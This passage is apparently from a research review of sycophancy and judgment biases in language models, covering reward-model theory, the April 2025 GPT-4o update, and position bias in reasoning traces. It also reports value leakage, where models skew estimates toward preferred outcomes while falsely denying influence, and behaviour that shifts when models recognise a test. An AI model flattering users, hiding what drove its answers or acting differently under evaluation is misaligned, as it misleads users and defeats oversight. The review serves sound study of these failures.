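Suppose a user states a false belief and the model initially agrees with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the responses that agree and $m_0$ the average over those that correct the user. The probability of agreeing then changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

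Agreement grows only if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. For example, suppose the model agrees 20 per cent of the time, every agreeing response gets a reward of 1, every correction gets 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $m_1$ is 2.72, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 1.34, so agreement rises by 20 percentage points, to 40 per cent. If the model had started at 1 per cent, agreement would have risen only to 2.7 per cent. The reward adds 1 to the log-odds of agreeing in both cases, but a model that almost always gives the correct answer has few agreeing responses to reinforce.

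The average reward can be a poor guide when optimization is strong. The table compares two invented reward models for a model that initially agrees 20 per cent of the time. The first always scores agreement 1 point higher than correction. The second scores agreement 1 point lower in nine cases out of ten and 3 points higher in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing response is very persuasive.

| Strength of optimization, β | Agreement, first reward model (%) | Agreement, second reward model (%) |
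|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 23 | 19 |
| 1 | 40 | 37 |
| 2 | 65 | 91 |

On average, the second reward model scores correcting the user 0.6 higher than agreeing. Light training against this reward model slightly reduces agreement, but strong training concentrates on the rare responses with the highest scores and makes the language model agree with users nearly always.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to the judges. If the reward model fits their choices perfectly, the average lead of agreement in reward equals the average log-odds with which judges prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. Counting how often agreement wins is not enough. If judges prefer agreement 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average is

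$$0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09,$$

and the learned reward leans slightly towards correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They used questions containing a false suggestion or an unfounded objection, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best response from increasingly large samples. As the samples grew, agreement increased on the questions where the reward favoured it and decreased on the others. Preference training can therefore increase or decrease agreement overall, depending on the questions, which is consistent with both Sharma and colleagues' results and the opposite trends in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

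The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, which real training lacks. As a remedy, it suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. In the first example, a penalty of 1 would keep agreement at 20 per cent. This method requires a reliable way to detect such responses, and Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it.

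They also conjecture that judges reward agreement most when rating responses to their own prompts, because a judge who shares the user's mistake will see a correction as an error. Sharma and colleagues' judges had not written the prompts, so their results may understate how much agreement is rewarded in products that learn from their own users' ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to restore an earlier version because the updated model tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health.

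In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its forum, OpenAI explained that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and that in this update it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users who give such ratings are judging replies to their own messages, as in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. In OpenAI's own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to change its training methods and its system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation.

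The case shows that post-training can make a widely used assistant noticeably more sycophantic within one update, but it doesn't show which stage is responsible. According to OpenAI's description of its procedure, quoted in Willison (2025), the company starts with a pretrained model and first applies supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI blamed the feedback based on its own investigation, and outsiders had no intermediate checkpoints to test. The behaviour was also broader than the flips in the experiments above, since a model could keep every factual answer under pressure and still encourage a user's rash decision.

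### Other biases that tuning brings out

Researchers have also asked where human-like errors of judgment in models come from. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested three such errors, including the certainty effect, a preference for a sure reward over a risky one that is worth more on average. In the paper's example, a model chooses between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, and then between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 option is worth more on average both times, so a model that chooses it at first but switches to the $3,000 when that becomes certain shows the effect.

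Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. The third error, the decoy effect, occurs when adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more attractive. The bias score is the share of answers in the expected direction when the prompt contains the biasing element, minus the share for a matched prompt without it. A score of 1 is the strongest possible bias, and a negative score means a bias in the opposite direction.

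| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-003, tuned | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

All three tuned models scored higher than their base versions on all three measures. The decoy effect was less consistent, and when the decoy favoured the more expensive product, Flan-T5 moved opposite to the human bias. The base models' low scores are ambiguous, because a model scores zero if it reasons correctly but also if it ignores the question and always picks the same option. Itzhak and colleagues also determined the models' answers differently, using the most probable of several candidate answers for base models and the written response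 for tuned ones.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied what determines which biases a finetuned model has. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran every combination with three random seeds, because randomness in training also affects the scores, and measured 32 biases in each resulting model.

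Models had more similar biases when they shared pretraining than when they shared instruction data, which is evidence that instruction data did not create the biases. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are tight and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and grouping them randomly gave 0.014. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets showed the same pattern.

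A score of 0.104 still means that the groups overlap a great deal. In a more detailed comparison of scores for individual scenarios, instruction data also had a statistically significant influence, about half as strong as that of pretraining. T5 and OLMo differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, so "pretraining" here covers everything that distinguishes one base model from another. The experiment varied only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show whether preference optimization or reinforcement learning would have made the models more alike.

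The two studies are compatible if tuning brings out tendencies that differ between base models. For example, OLMo-7B's own instruction tuning raised its belief bias score on invalid arguments from 0.00 to 0.53 but lowered it on valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32, whereas T5's score on valid arguments rose to 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model kept the direction of their original bias.

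## Biases in reasoning models and current assistants

In most of the experiments described so far, the model had to answer immediately. Current assistants often write out their reasoning first. Ordinary models do this when the prompt asks for it, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning models learn in training to write out long reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. If shallow heuristics are quick guesses, reasoning should weaken them.

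### Reasoning reduces most option-order bias

Li and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their MMLU prompts. The table shows how many points higher accuracy was when the correct answer had the best letter than when it had the worst. For the last column, they also included five solved examples with written reasoning in the prompt.

| Model | Immediate answer | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, five examples |
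|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Without examples, reasoning narrowed the spread in six of the eight models. It also made size less important, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model was steadier with reasoning than the 235-billion-parameter model without it. Reasoning did not help GPT-5.2, which had the widest spread of all with five examples. Li and colleagues describe the bias in that condition as consistently low, overlooking this result.

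The letter preference may remain even if the spread is smaller. Working out the solution in writing may give the correct option too large a lead for the preference to overturn. The preference could still determine the answer to any question that the reasoning leaves open.

Li and colleagues also tested the built-in thinking modes of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Thinking reduced position bias in V3.2. V4 already had little bias without it, and thinking slightly lowered its accuracy, perhaps because the extra reasoning hurt on simple questions. The conclusion that thinking models have almost no position bias therefore rests on two models from one developer. In models without a thinking mode switched on, step-by-step prompts still left spreads of 20 to 30 points in some languages.

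Thinking also reduced context-position bias in the 20-document test. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. In 25, the non-thinking version failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 18 it missed the most relevant document. They found no clear reason for the other 22. Comparing documents takes several steps, so writing the steps down plausibly helps.

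### The remaining bias is in the longest traces

*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) measured position bias on each question and found that it grows with the length of the reasoning trace. The experiments covered 13 combinations of model and test, using DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters), two smaller models distilled from it, and two others that reasoned when prompted. In 12 of the 13 combinations, questions with longer traces had more position bias even after a correction for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.11 and 0.41.

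DeepSeek-R1 shows how this can coexist with a low average. Its bias score was 0.019 overall but 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest traces. If the overall score is the average of the four quarters, the other three average

$$\frac{4 \times 0.019 - 0.071}{3} \approx 0.002,$$

so the longest traces contain more than 90 per cent of the bias. An experimenter who looked only at the overall score would miss nearly all of it.

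Question difficulty could produce the same pattern. Hard questions tend to require longer traces and leave smaller margins between answer options, so a fixed preference for a position can decide more of them. Correcting for accuracy removes only part of this effect, because accuracy counts an answer as correct however small its margin.

To address the problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they cut traces at different points and let the model continue from there. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 switched to an option in a favoured position in 16 per cent of cases after the earliest cuts and 32 per cent after the latest. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers chose where to cut. But only a long trace can be cut late, so the late cuts may come mainly from hard questions. Comparing early and late cuts within the same traces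 would remove that difference in difficulty.

A bias towards a particular letter or position could also make reasoning traces longer. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they read a question. When later reasoning contradicts that guess, the model tends to reflect excessively, which lengthens the trace. The bias would have this effect if it contributed to the guess.

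Research on social bias (answers that depend on stereotypes about groups of people) also suggests that the length of a reasoning trace alone explains little. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports correlations of −0.15 to −0.23 between trace length and correct answers, so length accounts for at most about 5 per cent of the variation in correctness. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of Qwen3 models, traces with overthinking averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the rest, but overthinking still predicted biased answers after the researchers removed the part of it that length explained.

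*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) proposes that as a trace gets longer, the model becomes more confident in whichever answer it is already moving toward. This corrects some biased answers and creates others, depending on whether the points the trace accumulates are biased. The same explanation could apply to position bias.

*More Thinking, More Bias* concludes that reasoning replaces one position bias with another. When models answered immediately, the bias was strong in a Llama assistant and weak in a Qwen one, and it was unrelated to the length of the model's reasoning traces on the same questions. If the truncation result holds up, option-order bias in reasoning models changes form as well as shrinking.

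### Choices with nothing to calculate

Reasoning can settle a multiple-choice question because there is a correct answer to find, but many decisions have no correct answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another with an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The better choice depends on how much risk the investor will accept.

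When models had to answer with a single letter, they avoided risk and ranked investments consistently. But changing an investment's position in the list could change how strongly a model preferred it, which affected the choice when two options were nearly equal. Buchanan and Foster compare these one-letter answers to fast, intuitive judgments in people.

Position also influences reasoning models when they judge other models' responses. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models consistently favoured the last response or option. This preference was much weaker on factual questions than on questions about which response people would prefer. The paper suggests that it arises because training examples for reasoning end with the answer, so later text resembles a conclusion. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a specialised reasoning model, showed a similar preference,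 so training on long reasoning traces can't be the only cause.

### More reasoning did not reduce human-like errors of judgment

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) varied how long models could reason about 30 management scenarios. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger one of six biases known from psychology. These included anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls an estimate toward it, and framing, in which a choice changes when the prompt presents the same outcomes as losses instead of gains.

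The models chose from a scale of numbered options, ten times for each version. The bias score is

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1},$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average choices with and without the biasing element, $n$ is the number of options, and $k$ is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction. If an anchor raises the average choice from 4.0 to 5.6 on an 11-option scale, the score is 0.16.

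Setting a limit on reasoning was a poor way to control its length. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens each model used.

| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 reasoned for the same length under every token limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the smallest limit. Kraishan therefore compared the scores with the tokens used instead of the limit requested. The shifts did not reliably shrink in any model as reasoning got longer. Shifts were 0.031 larger on average in reasoning models than in comparable models without reasoning, but the confidence interval (−0.010 to 0.074) includes zero.

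Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, with an average score of 0.163. Framing averaged −0.336, so the models reacted to the wording in the opposite way to people. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, averaged −0.586, though results varied widely across the five scenarios.

The loss-aversion result makes the overall finding harder to interpret. As Kraishan notes, a chooser who maximised the average payoff would give the same pattern. The measure counts the size of a shift as bias, whatever its direction, so a model that calculated more carefully could look more biased. Loss aversion makes up roughly a third of the average shift size, enough to hide an improvement elsewhere. Anchoring doesn't have this problem, and Kraishan found no reliable benefit from reasoning there either.

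The test also covers only short reasoning, from none to a few thousand tokens, and has five scenarios per bias. Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, which was not quite statistically significant. The instruction is easy to try, but it would leave more than 90 per cent of the effect in place.

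### Reasoning resists a wrong suggestion best when the model can recompute the answer

A user's suggestion is a clearer test, because the experimenter can choose questions that can or can't be solved by calculation. Gupta and colleagues put "I think the answer is X" before arithmetic problems and knowledge questions, where X was a wrong option. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that Tülu 3 8B changed to X, with and without reasoning first, at checkpoints from its last two stages of post-training.

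| Checkpoint | Arithmetic, immediate | Arithmetic, reasoning | Knowledge, immediate | Knowledge, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After preference optimization | 79 | 19 | 88 | 63 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90 | 1 | 96 | 65 |
| Both together | 84 | 10 | 92 | 64 |

Reasoning removed almost all flips on arithmetic but only about a third on knowledge questions. A model can recompute an arithmetic answer from the numbers in the prompt, which gives the right answer a large margin whatever the user suggested. For a factual question, it can only rely on the same memory as before, while the suggestion is still in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with the results but did not measure the margins during reasoning.

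In arithmetic, reinforcement learning made Tülu 3's immediate answers easier to sway and its reasoned answers nearly immune. The training rewarded correct solutions to maths problems, which could explain why the reasoned answers became harder to sway. Testing immediate answers alone would suggest that the training had only made the model worse.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on a wider mix of factual and mathematical questions. The suggested answer came either from the user or from a Stanford professor mentioned in the prompt. The table shows how often, in per cent, the models changed an originally correct answer to the suggested one.

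| Model | User, immediate | User, reasoning | Professor, immediate | Professor, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, in some cases a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flipped more often after reasoning, about twice as often when the suggestion came from the user. The models are old by current standards, but the results show that the benefit depends on the model as well as the question. Because o3-mini is a reasoning model and may reason privately even when prompted to answer directly, its comparison shows only the effect of asking for a written explanation.

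### The written reasoning rarely mentions the suggestion

A careful reader could discount an answer if the model's reasoning showed that it had followed the user's suggestion, but early research found that it often doesn't. Kraishan reports that Turpin and others showed in 2023 that a model can plausibly explain an answer without mentioning the cue that caused it. In 2025, Chen and others found that reasoning models mention the hints that changed their answers in only a minority of cases, though still more often than ordinary models do.

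Gupta and colleagues looked for such admissions in 109 traces in which Tülu 3 or OLMo 2 had switched to the user's wrong answer on a knowledge question. A keyword search found two candidates, but neither referred to the user's suggestion. Admissions must have been rare, even though the search could have missed unusual wording and nine of the stored traces were incomplete.

Feng and colleagues found that, on questions with a right answer, some traces reached the suggested option through calculation errors, invented facts or contradictory steps. A suggestion barely changed the length, vocabulary, sentence structure or emotional tone of the reasoning, so a person or program would have to check the argument itself to recognise these traces.

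Feng and colleagues call such justifications deceptive. But a wrong calculation can also be an ordinary mistake, so a single faulty trace doesn't show why the error occurred. The evidence that the suggestion affects answers comes from comparing those given with and without it.

They also investigated whether the model decides first and then writes an argument to fit. In three open models, they divided each trace into ten parts and used the internal vectors to estimate how strongly the model favoured its original answer over the suggested one. The models already leaned toward the suggestion before writing anything, but their preference kept changing during the reasoning, so the trace seems to contribute to the final answer. When the preference moved back toward the original answer, the text rarely contained an explicit correction, so the visible reasoning is an incomplete record of shifts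 in both directions.

### Agreement that involves no factual error

An assistant may praise bad behaviour without stating anything false, for example when a user asks whether they treated a friend fairly. Feng and colleagues' tests included about 3,000 prompts without a definitive answer, such as everyday moral dilemmas, requests for feedback and questions about social attitudes. All six models followed a suggested view much more often on these than on factual questions, whether or not they reasoned first.

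Some of this agreement may be reasonable, since a user's preferences can be relevant to a question of taste or values. The traces that left out the arguments against the suggested view were more troubling. Fact-checking may not catch these omissions, because every sentence in such a trace can be true.

The method also misses flattery that doesn't depend on the user's stated preference, because it counts only changes from the answer a model gives when no one has expressed one. An assistant that approved of every user's conduct would also approve in the neutral version, so its sycophancy rate would be zero. Detecting that kind of flattery requires an outside standard, such as the verdicts of people who don't know the user. For the same reason, a test of changed answers could have missed how the 2025 version of GPT-4o encouraged impulsive decisions.

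### Answers that follow the model's own values

Newer models often ignore planted hints, so tests that count undisclosed hints have become less informative. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Value Leakage* and test instead for the influence of the model's own preferences. They call it value leakage when these preferences change an answer against the user's wishes, and covert value leakage when neither the answer nor the reasoning discloses their influence.

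In one experiment, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a bet depends on the estimate. If it is above a certain number, the money goes to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Another version swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's own typical estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model should land on the good side about half the time. The measure is

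$$\text{bias} = 2\,(p - 0.5),$$

where $p$ is the share of estimates on the good side. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that roughly 90 per cent of their estimates were on the good side. GPT-5.6 had the lowest score among the frontier models, 0.16, or 58 per cent.

One trace from Claude Opus 4.6 shows how this happens. An estimate below 40 million would lead to the good donation. The model first estimated 54 million, then repeatedly revised its assumptions, reaching 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Along the way, it wrote several times that it would ignore the bet and give its honest estimate.

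A single estimate can't prove a bias, because an unaffected model also lands on the good side half the time. Betley and colleagues therefore calculate how many traces must have been biased to produce the overall result. Suppose 90 of 100 estimates are on the good side. If unbiased traces split evenly, the 10 on the bad side are matched by 10 unbiased traces on the good side, and the other 80 are biased. If the model denies any influence in 50 of the 90 traces on the good side, only 40 traces there contain no denial. Even if all 40 of those are biased, another 40 biased traces remain, so at least 40 denials are false.

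By this calculation, a large share of the bias in Claude models came with false denials. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote that they were aiming for the good donation. The researchers could read only summaries of most closed models' reasoning, but the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 also almost never acknowledged the bet's influence. The final responses revealed even less than the reasoning and mostly didn't mention the bias.

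### Why longer reasoning can look less biased than it is

In most of the models that Betley and colleagues tested on the bet, longer reasoning traces had less bias, the opposite of the pattern in *More Thinking, More Bias*. They warn that this result may be misleading, because a model may stop reasoning as soon as its estimate is favorable and continue when it isn't.

An example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model's first estimate is equally likely to fall on either side. The model stops if the estimate is on the good side, and otherwise makes one fresh estimate and accepts it.

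| Traces | Share of all traces | On the good side | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, one estimate | 50% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Long, two estimates | 50% | 50% | 0.0 |
| All | 100% | 75% | 0.5 |

Continuing to reason caused the bias, since the model would have had none if it had always stopped after one estimate. Even so, the long traces look unbiased and the short ones completely biased.

The actual traces partly fit this example. Betley and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7's estimates moved further toward the good side as a trace went on, and that models tended to reason for longer when the first estimate was on the bad side. But Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings. That comparison is more convincing than one between long and short traces, because the researchers chose the setting, not the model. Reasoning may therefore help on average, even though models sometimes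 use it to reach the preferred result.

### Favouring a company's own models

The bet is artificial, and several models identified it as an attempt to manipulate them. Betley and colleagues also asked more realistic questions, such as how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. The user mentioned a possible investment in one AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said it had affected the estimate.

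Some of this difference could be reasonable if the question is read as being about the named company. That explanation is weaker for a second test, which asked whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models. The user quoted a sceptical post that only tagged one company, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave more optimistic answers when the post tagged Anthropic.

Labels had a similar effect when coding agents graded written responses. One model had written all the responses, but the file attributed them to different models. Every agent gave higher scores to responses labelled as coming from more capable models. The agents judged by the label instead of the content, as models can choose an answer by its letter in a multiple-choice test. Anthropic's Claude Code also scored responses attributed to Claude Opus 3 above those attributed to GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the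 reverse on one of two sets of responses. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

These results can't be used to rank the developers. Many of the effects were small. Betley and colleagues also designed most of the tests while trying them on Claude, which probably makes Claude look worse. A model may also score low because it has weaker preferences about the outcome, rather than because it is better at setting them aside.

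### What developers' tests can miss

The summary in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. It also places Sonnet 5 below the company's more capable recent models on overall alignment. The comparison with Sonnet 4.6 doesn't show how often Sonnet 5 still wrongly agrees with users. A model can also score better on sycophancy just by disagreeing more often, so a test needs to include cases in which the user is right.

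Reviewing conversations one at a time can't reveal every bias. Betley and colleagues note that Claude models score highly in recent system cards for honesty and for reasoning that matches their behaviour, yet the same models failed most of the researchers' tests. A reader who sees only an estimate of 36 million spots can't tell that the model would have given a higher number if the bet had been reversed. The bias appears only when someone changes the irrelevant detail and compares many answers. This also makes it hard to train away, because when training rewards single responses, there is no correct estimate to compare them with.

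Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the model's audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The post criticises the card for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a low rate of sycophancy in an audit could overstate or understate the rate in ordinary use.

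## The parts of a network that produce the biases

Changing a prompt can reveal a bias, but to find which parts of the network cause it, researchers have to examine the vectors inside the model and alter some of them. The most detailed study of letter bias used very small models, while the work on deference used models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

### The preference for "A" in GPT-2

Li and Gao gave the four GPT-2 models five multiple-choice tests and kept only questions whose right answer was not A, so choosing A was always a mistake. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose A.

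| GPT-2 model | Completing a sentence with a name (2 options) | Logical deduction (3 options) | Choosing a later year (4 options) | ARC (4 options) | CommonsenseQA (5 options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 124M | 45.5 | 63.0 | 32.1 | 54.6 | 34.8 |
| Medium, 355M | 97.4 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 81.5 |
| Large, 774M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| XL, 1.5B | 85.8 | 17.0 | 98.0 | 69.9 | 97.7 |

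The preference is strongest in the two middle models rather than changing steadily with size, and in XL it ranges from 17 to 98 per cent depending on the test. Lack of ability can't fully explain it, because GPT-2 models do well on the name and year tasks when these are written as ordinary sentences to complete. The bias also remained when the options were random characters or random words.

To find its source, Li and Gao used a method called the logit lens. A model normally converts only its final vector into logits. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector partway through the network, or to the output of a single component:

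$$\text{logits}(h)=W_U\,\sigma(h),$$

where $h$ is the vector, $\sigma$ rescales it and $W_U$ contains one direction for each token. Li and Gao did this at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the right letter's logit from A's. A large positive difference means that the component favours A.

Among the MLP layers, the difference was largest late in the network. The main layers were layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small (counting from 0), layer 20 of 24 in Medium, layer 34 of 36 in Large, and layers 37, 38 and 44 of 48 in XL. The last one or two layers favoured the correct letter in every model, but by then A's lead was too large for them to reverse.

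An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of vectors, $m=\sum_n k_n v_n$, where the vectors $v_n$ are fixed by training and the weights $k_n$ depend on the prompt. In each suspect layer, Li and Gao took the ten vectors that contributed most and kept those that put A more than 4 logits ahead of the right letter. Only a few qualified, and they differed between model sizes. The vector in Medium favoured the tokens "a", "an" and "another". The main one in Large favoured "A", "An" and fragments such as "Aires". Those in Small favoured common sentence openings such as "The" and "In" as well as "A". The smaller models may therefore answer A partly because the English word "a" is a likely start to a phrase after a colon.

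Some attention heads also favoured A, again mostly in later layers. In two heads of GPT-2 Small, the last token of the prompt gave more weight to the letter A in the list of options than to the correct letter B.

### Why the edited models scored 100 per cent

Li and Gao then edited the vectors they had found:

$$v' = v - u_A + 8\,u_c,$$

where $u_A$ is the direction for A in $W_U$ and $u_c$ is the direction for the correct letter. Editing one vector in GPT-2 Small raised accuracy to 100 per cent on all five tests. Edits to the main vectors in Large and XL gave at least 90 per cent.

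These scores don't show that the edited models can answer the questions, because the formula already contains the right answer. If the rescaling is ignored, the edit changes the correct letter's logit by

$$k\,(8\,|u_c|^2 - u_A\cdot u_c),$$

which is a large bonus whenever the weight $k$ is large and positive. Putting a wrong letter in place of $c$ should raise that letter in the same way. Without any edit, a solved example in the prompt left the models' average accuracy between 23 and 47 per cent.

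The edit to the attention heads has the same flaw, because it swapped a head's attention to A with its attention to the correct letter. Making this swap in one head of GPT-2 Medium raised accuracy on the name task to above 90 per cent, but the correct answer in that task was always B. Accuracy on the other four tests was at most 28 per cent.

The edits show that a single MLP vector can control which letter GPT-2 produces. A better test of the bias would remove only the vector's contribution to A and check whether the answers moved to the correct option or to another wrong one.

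### Choosing an option before its letter

More capable models seem to answer in two steps. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a model's internal vectors. On school science questions, a probe could predict from the vector at the line break after each option whether the model would choose that option. After the last option, but before the word "Answer", a second probe could predict which of the four the model would choose.

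To find out whether this early signal represents an option or a letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and kept the option texts in the same order. At the line break after the last option, the probe could still predict the position of the chosen text but not its new letter. At the end of the prompt, it could predict the letter but not the position. The model appears to choose the text first and then link it to a letter.

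A probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it, so Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the vector that the second probe relied on with its value from another prompt. Replacing it at the opening bracket just before the letter strongly affected the answer, but replacing it at the line break after the last option had almost no effect. They also replaced the signal at the line breaks after individual options. This worked much better when they matched the options of the two prompts by letter than by text, so some information about letters is already present before the binding step, and the two steps probably overlap.

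Wong and colleagues didn't test for letter or position bias, but their account suggests where one could arise. During selection, an option might gain support from its place in the list. The first option is a plausible candidate because the model processes it before seeing any others to compare it with, and because the first option's vectors differed from those of the other options in both models. During binding, the model might select the right text but attach the wrong letter. A component near the output might also raise one letter regardless of which option the model had selected, as the MLP vectors do in GPT-2.

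Shuffling the letters helps distinguish these sources of bias. A bias in selection would stay with the position in the list, while a bias in binding or at the output would move with the letter. In GPT-3.5, the preference mostly moved with the letter, which suggests that it arises in binding or at the output. GPT-2 preferred A even without meaningful options, so its bias probably arises at the output.

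### Eight heads behind four kinds of cue

*Many Biases, One Circuit*, the October 2026 study that compared prompt formats, also looked for the attention heads that make models follow cues. Gupta and colleagues collected questions on which a cue had changed a correct answer, then used activation patching to replace a head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue.

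The researchers ranked the attention heads by how many flips patching each one reversed, then patched the top eight together on other flips. The cues were the four kinds used in the comparison of prompt formats, including the user's suggestion and the wrongly labelled example.

| Model | Flips reversed by eight heads (%) | By sixteen heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85 | 96 |
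| Gemma 2 9B | 69 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 44 | 58 |

In the first three models, random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so fewer than 1 per cent of them account for most of the effect. The figure for Llama may be slightly too high, because a fifth of the test flips were also used to select the heads. In Qwen2.5 14B, the effect is spread over more heads.

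The same heads serve several kinds of cue, rather than two of the eight serving each kind. When Gupta and colleagues selected heads using three kinds of cue and tested them on the fourth, the heads still reversed 81 to 98 per cent of the flips in Llama and 60 to 75 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. No single head was essential. In four of the five models tested, disabling the most important head reduced flips by at most one percentage point more than disabling a random one.

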